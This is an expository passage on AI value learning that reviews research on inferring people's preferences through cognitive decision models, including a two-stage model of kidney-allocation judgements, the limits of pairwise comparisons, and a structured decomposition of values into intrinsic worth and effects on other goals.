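A value learner without response times or brain scans can still use assumptions about how people decide. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built models that inferred people's preferences together with their false beliefs and their tendency to give in to temptation. Suppose somebody sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop she passes on the way. A system built on the assumption that she is rational will infer that she prefers doughnuts. Their models also allow for the possibility that she prefers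 the café but gives in when the doughnuts are close, and they use her other choices to decide between the two explanations.

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to judgements about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In an earlier interview study, many people had described simple rules, such as considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.

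Their model has two stages. An *editing rule* first turns each fact about a patient into a score, perhaps by ignoring it or by applying a threshold. A second rule then combines the scores and compares the patients. If h_i is the editing rule for fact i, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is

H(A, B) = σ(Σ_i [h_i(A) − h_i(B)]),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns a difference in total score into a probability. The basic version of this formula follows from four assumptions:

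1. The order in which somebody presents the patients makes no difference.
2. The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C.
3. For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some other patient would give exactly that probability.
4. The effects of changing two facts separately determine the effect of changing both.

A variant relaxes the fourth assumption, so that one fact can alter how a person scores another. The formula needs most of these assumptions to have any content. If we keep only the first and can number all the possible patients, we can give patient k a score of 2^k. The difference between two scores then identifies both patients (a difference of 6 can only be 8 − 2). The second stage could just look up the answer for that pair, so the formula would fit any set of judgements without explaining how people make them.

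Cousins and colleagues first tested the model on five simulated decision-makers whose rules they knew. One decision-maker gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with dependents, and a point to each who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference between the two scores. Suppose patient A would gain 12 years, has three dependents and has waited four years, while patient B would gain 10 years, has one dependent and has waited five. A scores two points and B scores one, so the decision-maker chooses A about 84 per cent of the time. This percentage would be the same if A had only one dependent.

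The model recovered the thresholds for dependents and waiting time. It predicted 76 per cent of this decision-maker's choices, compared with 74 per cent for logistic regression, which gives each fact a fixed weight, and 68 per cent for a decision tree. It did so even though the rule about years of life breaks the second assumption. If three patients would gain 12, 11 and 10 years and are otherwise alike, each beats the next 84 per cent of the time, and the first also beats the third 84 per cent of the time. If instead the first beats the second on years and the second beats the third on dependents, each still beats the next 84 per cent of the time, but the first leads the third by two points and wins about 98 per cent of the time. The first two probabilities therefore can't determine the third.

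They then used real judgements from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants. They trained a separate model for each person on 70 per cent of her answers and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average proportion of choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
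| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Drift-diffusion model with response times | 89% | 88% | Not tested |

The two-stage model did at least as well as every other method, including flexible ones such as neural networks and random forests. But its lead over logistic regression on real people was at most one percentage point, while accuracy typically varied between people by about five percentage points. Only the drift-diffusion model used response times, and it did slightly worse than the two-stage model. So in these studies, real response times gave no advantage in predicting choices, although they might still have improved estimates of how strongly people felt.

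In the two-stage model of one participant's choices, having any dependents mattered much more than how many, past crimes hardly mattered, and years of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents. Nobody knows whether she reasoned this way. Logistic regression predicted her choices almost as well (76 per cent against 78) without any thresholds. Cousins and colleagues accept that their explanations need testing with users.

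Even an accurate description of her reasoning might not show what she values. She may think that one child's need for a parent matters as much as three children's, or she may have ignored the number of children to save effort. A system that allocated kidneys for her should apply the threshold in the first case but not in the second. Cousins and colleagues' axioms describe an ideal way of deciding that people don't always follow. The researchers ask a related question about whether a system that rules out such deviations adopts people's actual decision processes or an idealised version of them.

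### When one comparison is too small a question

Nearly all these methods learn from comparisons between two options. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) argue that such comparisons can miss what people want from an automated rule. They replace a person's single ranking with several *priorities*, each of which ranks whole rules. For example, someone might want a rule to save as many people as possible, protect her family, and avoid placing most of the harm on one group.

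The last of these priorities depends on what the rule does in other cases. Suppose a hospital has to decide ten times which of two patients gets a kidney, and the patients are identical except that one belongs to group 1 and the other to group 2. A woman wants each group to receive about five kidneys. She has no reason to favour either patient in any one pair, so her answers might be evenly split. A system would infer that she doesn't care about the groups. It could then break every tie in favour of group 1 and give that group all ten kidneys. Flanigan and Si prove that a system can't detect the most extreme priorities of this kind from comparisons within single cases, even if it was designed to allow for them.

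The learner's difficulty in this example comes from the questions it chooses to ask. It could discover what she wants by examining her internal decision process, but asking her to compare two complete rules would be easier.

Conflicting priorities create a different difficulty. If a runaway trolley can spare either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers, she may have powerful reasons on both sides and no way to settle the matter, whereas she has hardly any reason to choose between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag. In both cases, her answer may be arbitrary if someone insists on one. Response times could be misleading here too, because choices in the drift-diffusion model take longest when r = 0. A learner that relied on this model could therefore mistake her long struggle over her mother for indifference.

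Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say they can't decide. In their simulations, this option considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed, even when people's reports didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. They also propose asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons.

### Designed structure or learned structure

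All these models face the objection that a general method with enough data often does better than a system built on researchers' own theory of the task, because it can discover patterns that they overlooked. Editing rules and lists of priorities may therefore be useful only while data are scarce. The kidney results are consistent with this, since the two-stage model's lead was small and each person had answered too few questions to show what a neural network could learn from millions. A built-in theory can also be wrong, and Hong and colleagues' result about continuous actions shows that a small error in the assumed model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards.

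De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a reason to keep some structure in models of people's values. People care about many things that they never get a chance to show. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, without knowing how the man behaves around scorpions. Statistical methods can predict which songs somebody will like from what similar people play, but there is no such data for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. We manage in these cases by inferring some values from others, as when we infer that the man doesn't want the scorpion because he values his health and it threatens that.

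De Font-Reaulx represents this reasoning by splitting the value of an outcome o into its intrinsic value, r(o), and its effect on the chances of other things a person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i).

Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −100 to having flu and 0 to avoiding it, and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The impact of being vaccinated is then −4 − (−10) = 6. If she assigns a value of −1 to a sore arm, the vaccination is worth 5 to her. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth −1 and she would refuse it. A system that had learned only that Miriam likes vaccinations would wrongly predict that she would accept it.

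This representation can also express the difference between Ruth and Paul. Ruth values a polite exchange for its own sake, but Paul does not, and his offer falls because he forms a false belief about the taste. A system trained only to predict their offers need not represent that difference, however much price data it receives.

The reply doesn't show that people have to design the structure themselves. A system that learned from what people write as well as what they buy would have many explanations of why they want things, and might learn from those to reason about scorpions. But it would still need a way to tell which parts of what it had learned represented values and which represented beliefs, and more data of the same kind might not provide one. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a system should do once it has the right structure. He describes a man who wants to smoke only because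 he wrongly believes that it will hardly affect his health. The system could model exactly how this belief makes him want a cigarette and still have no way to decide whether to help him get one.
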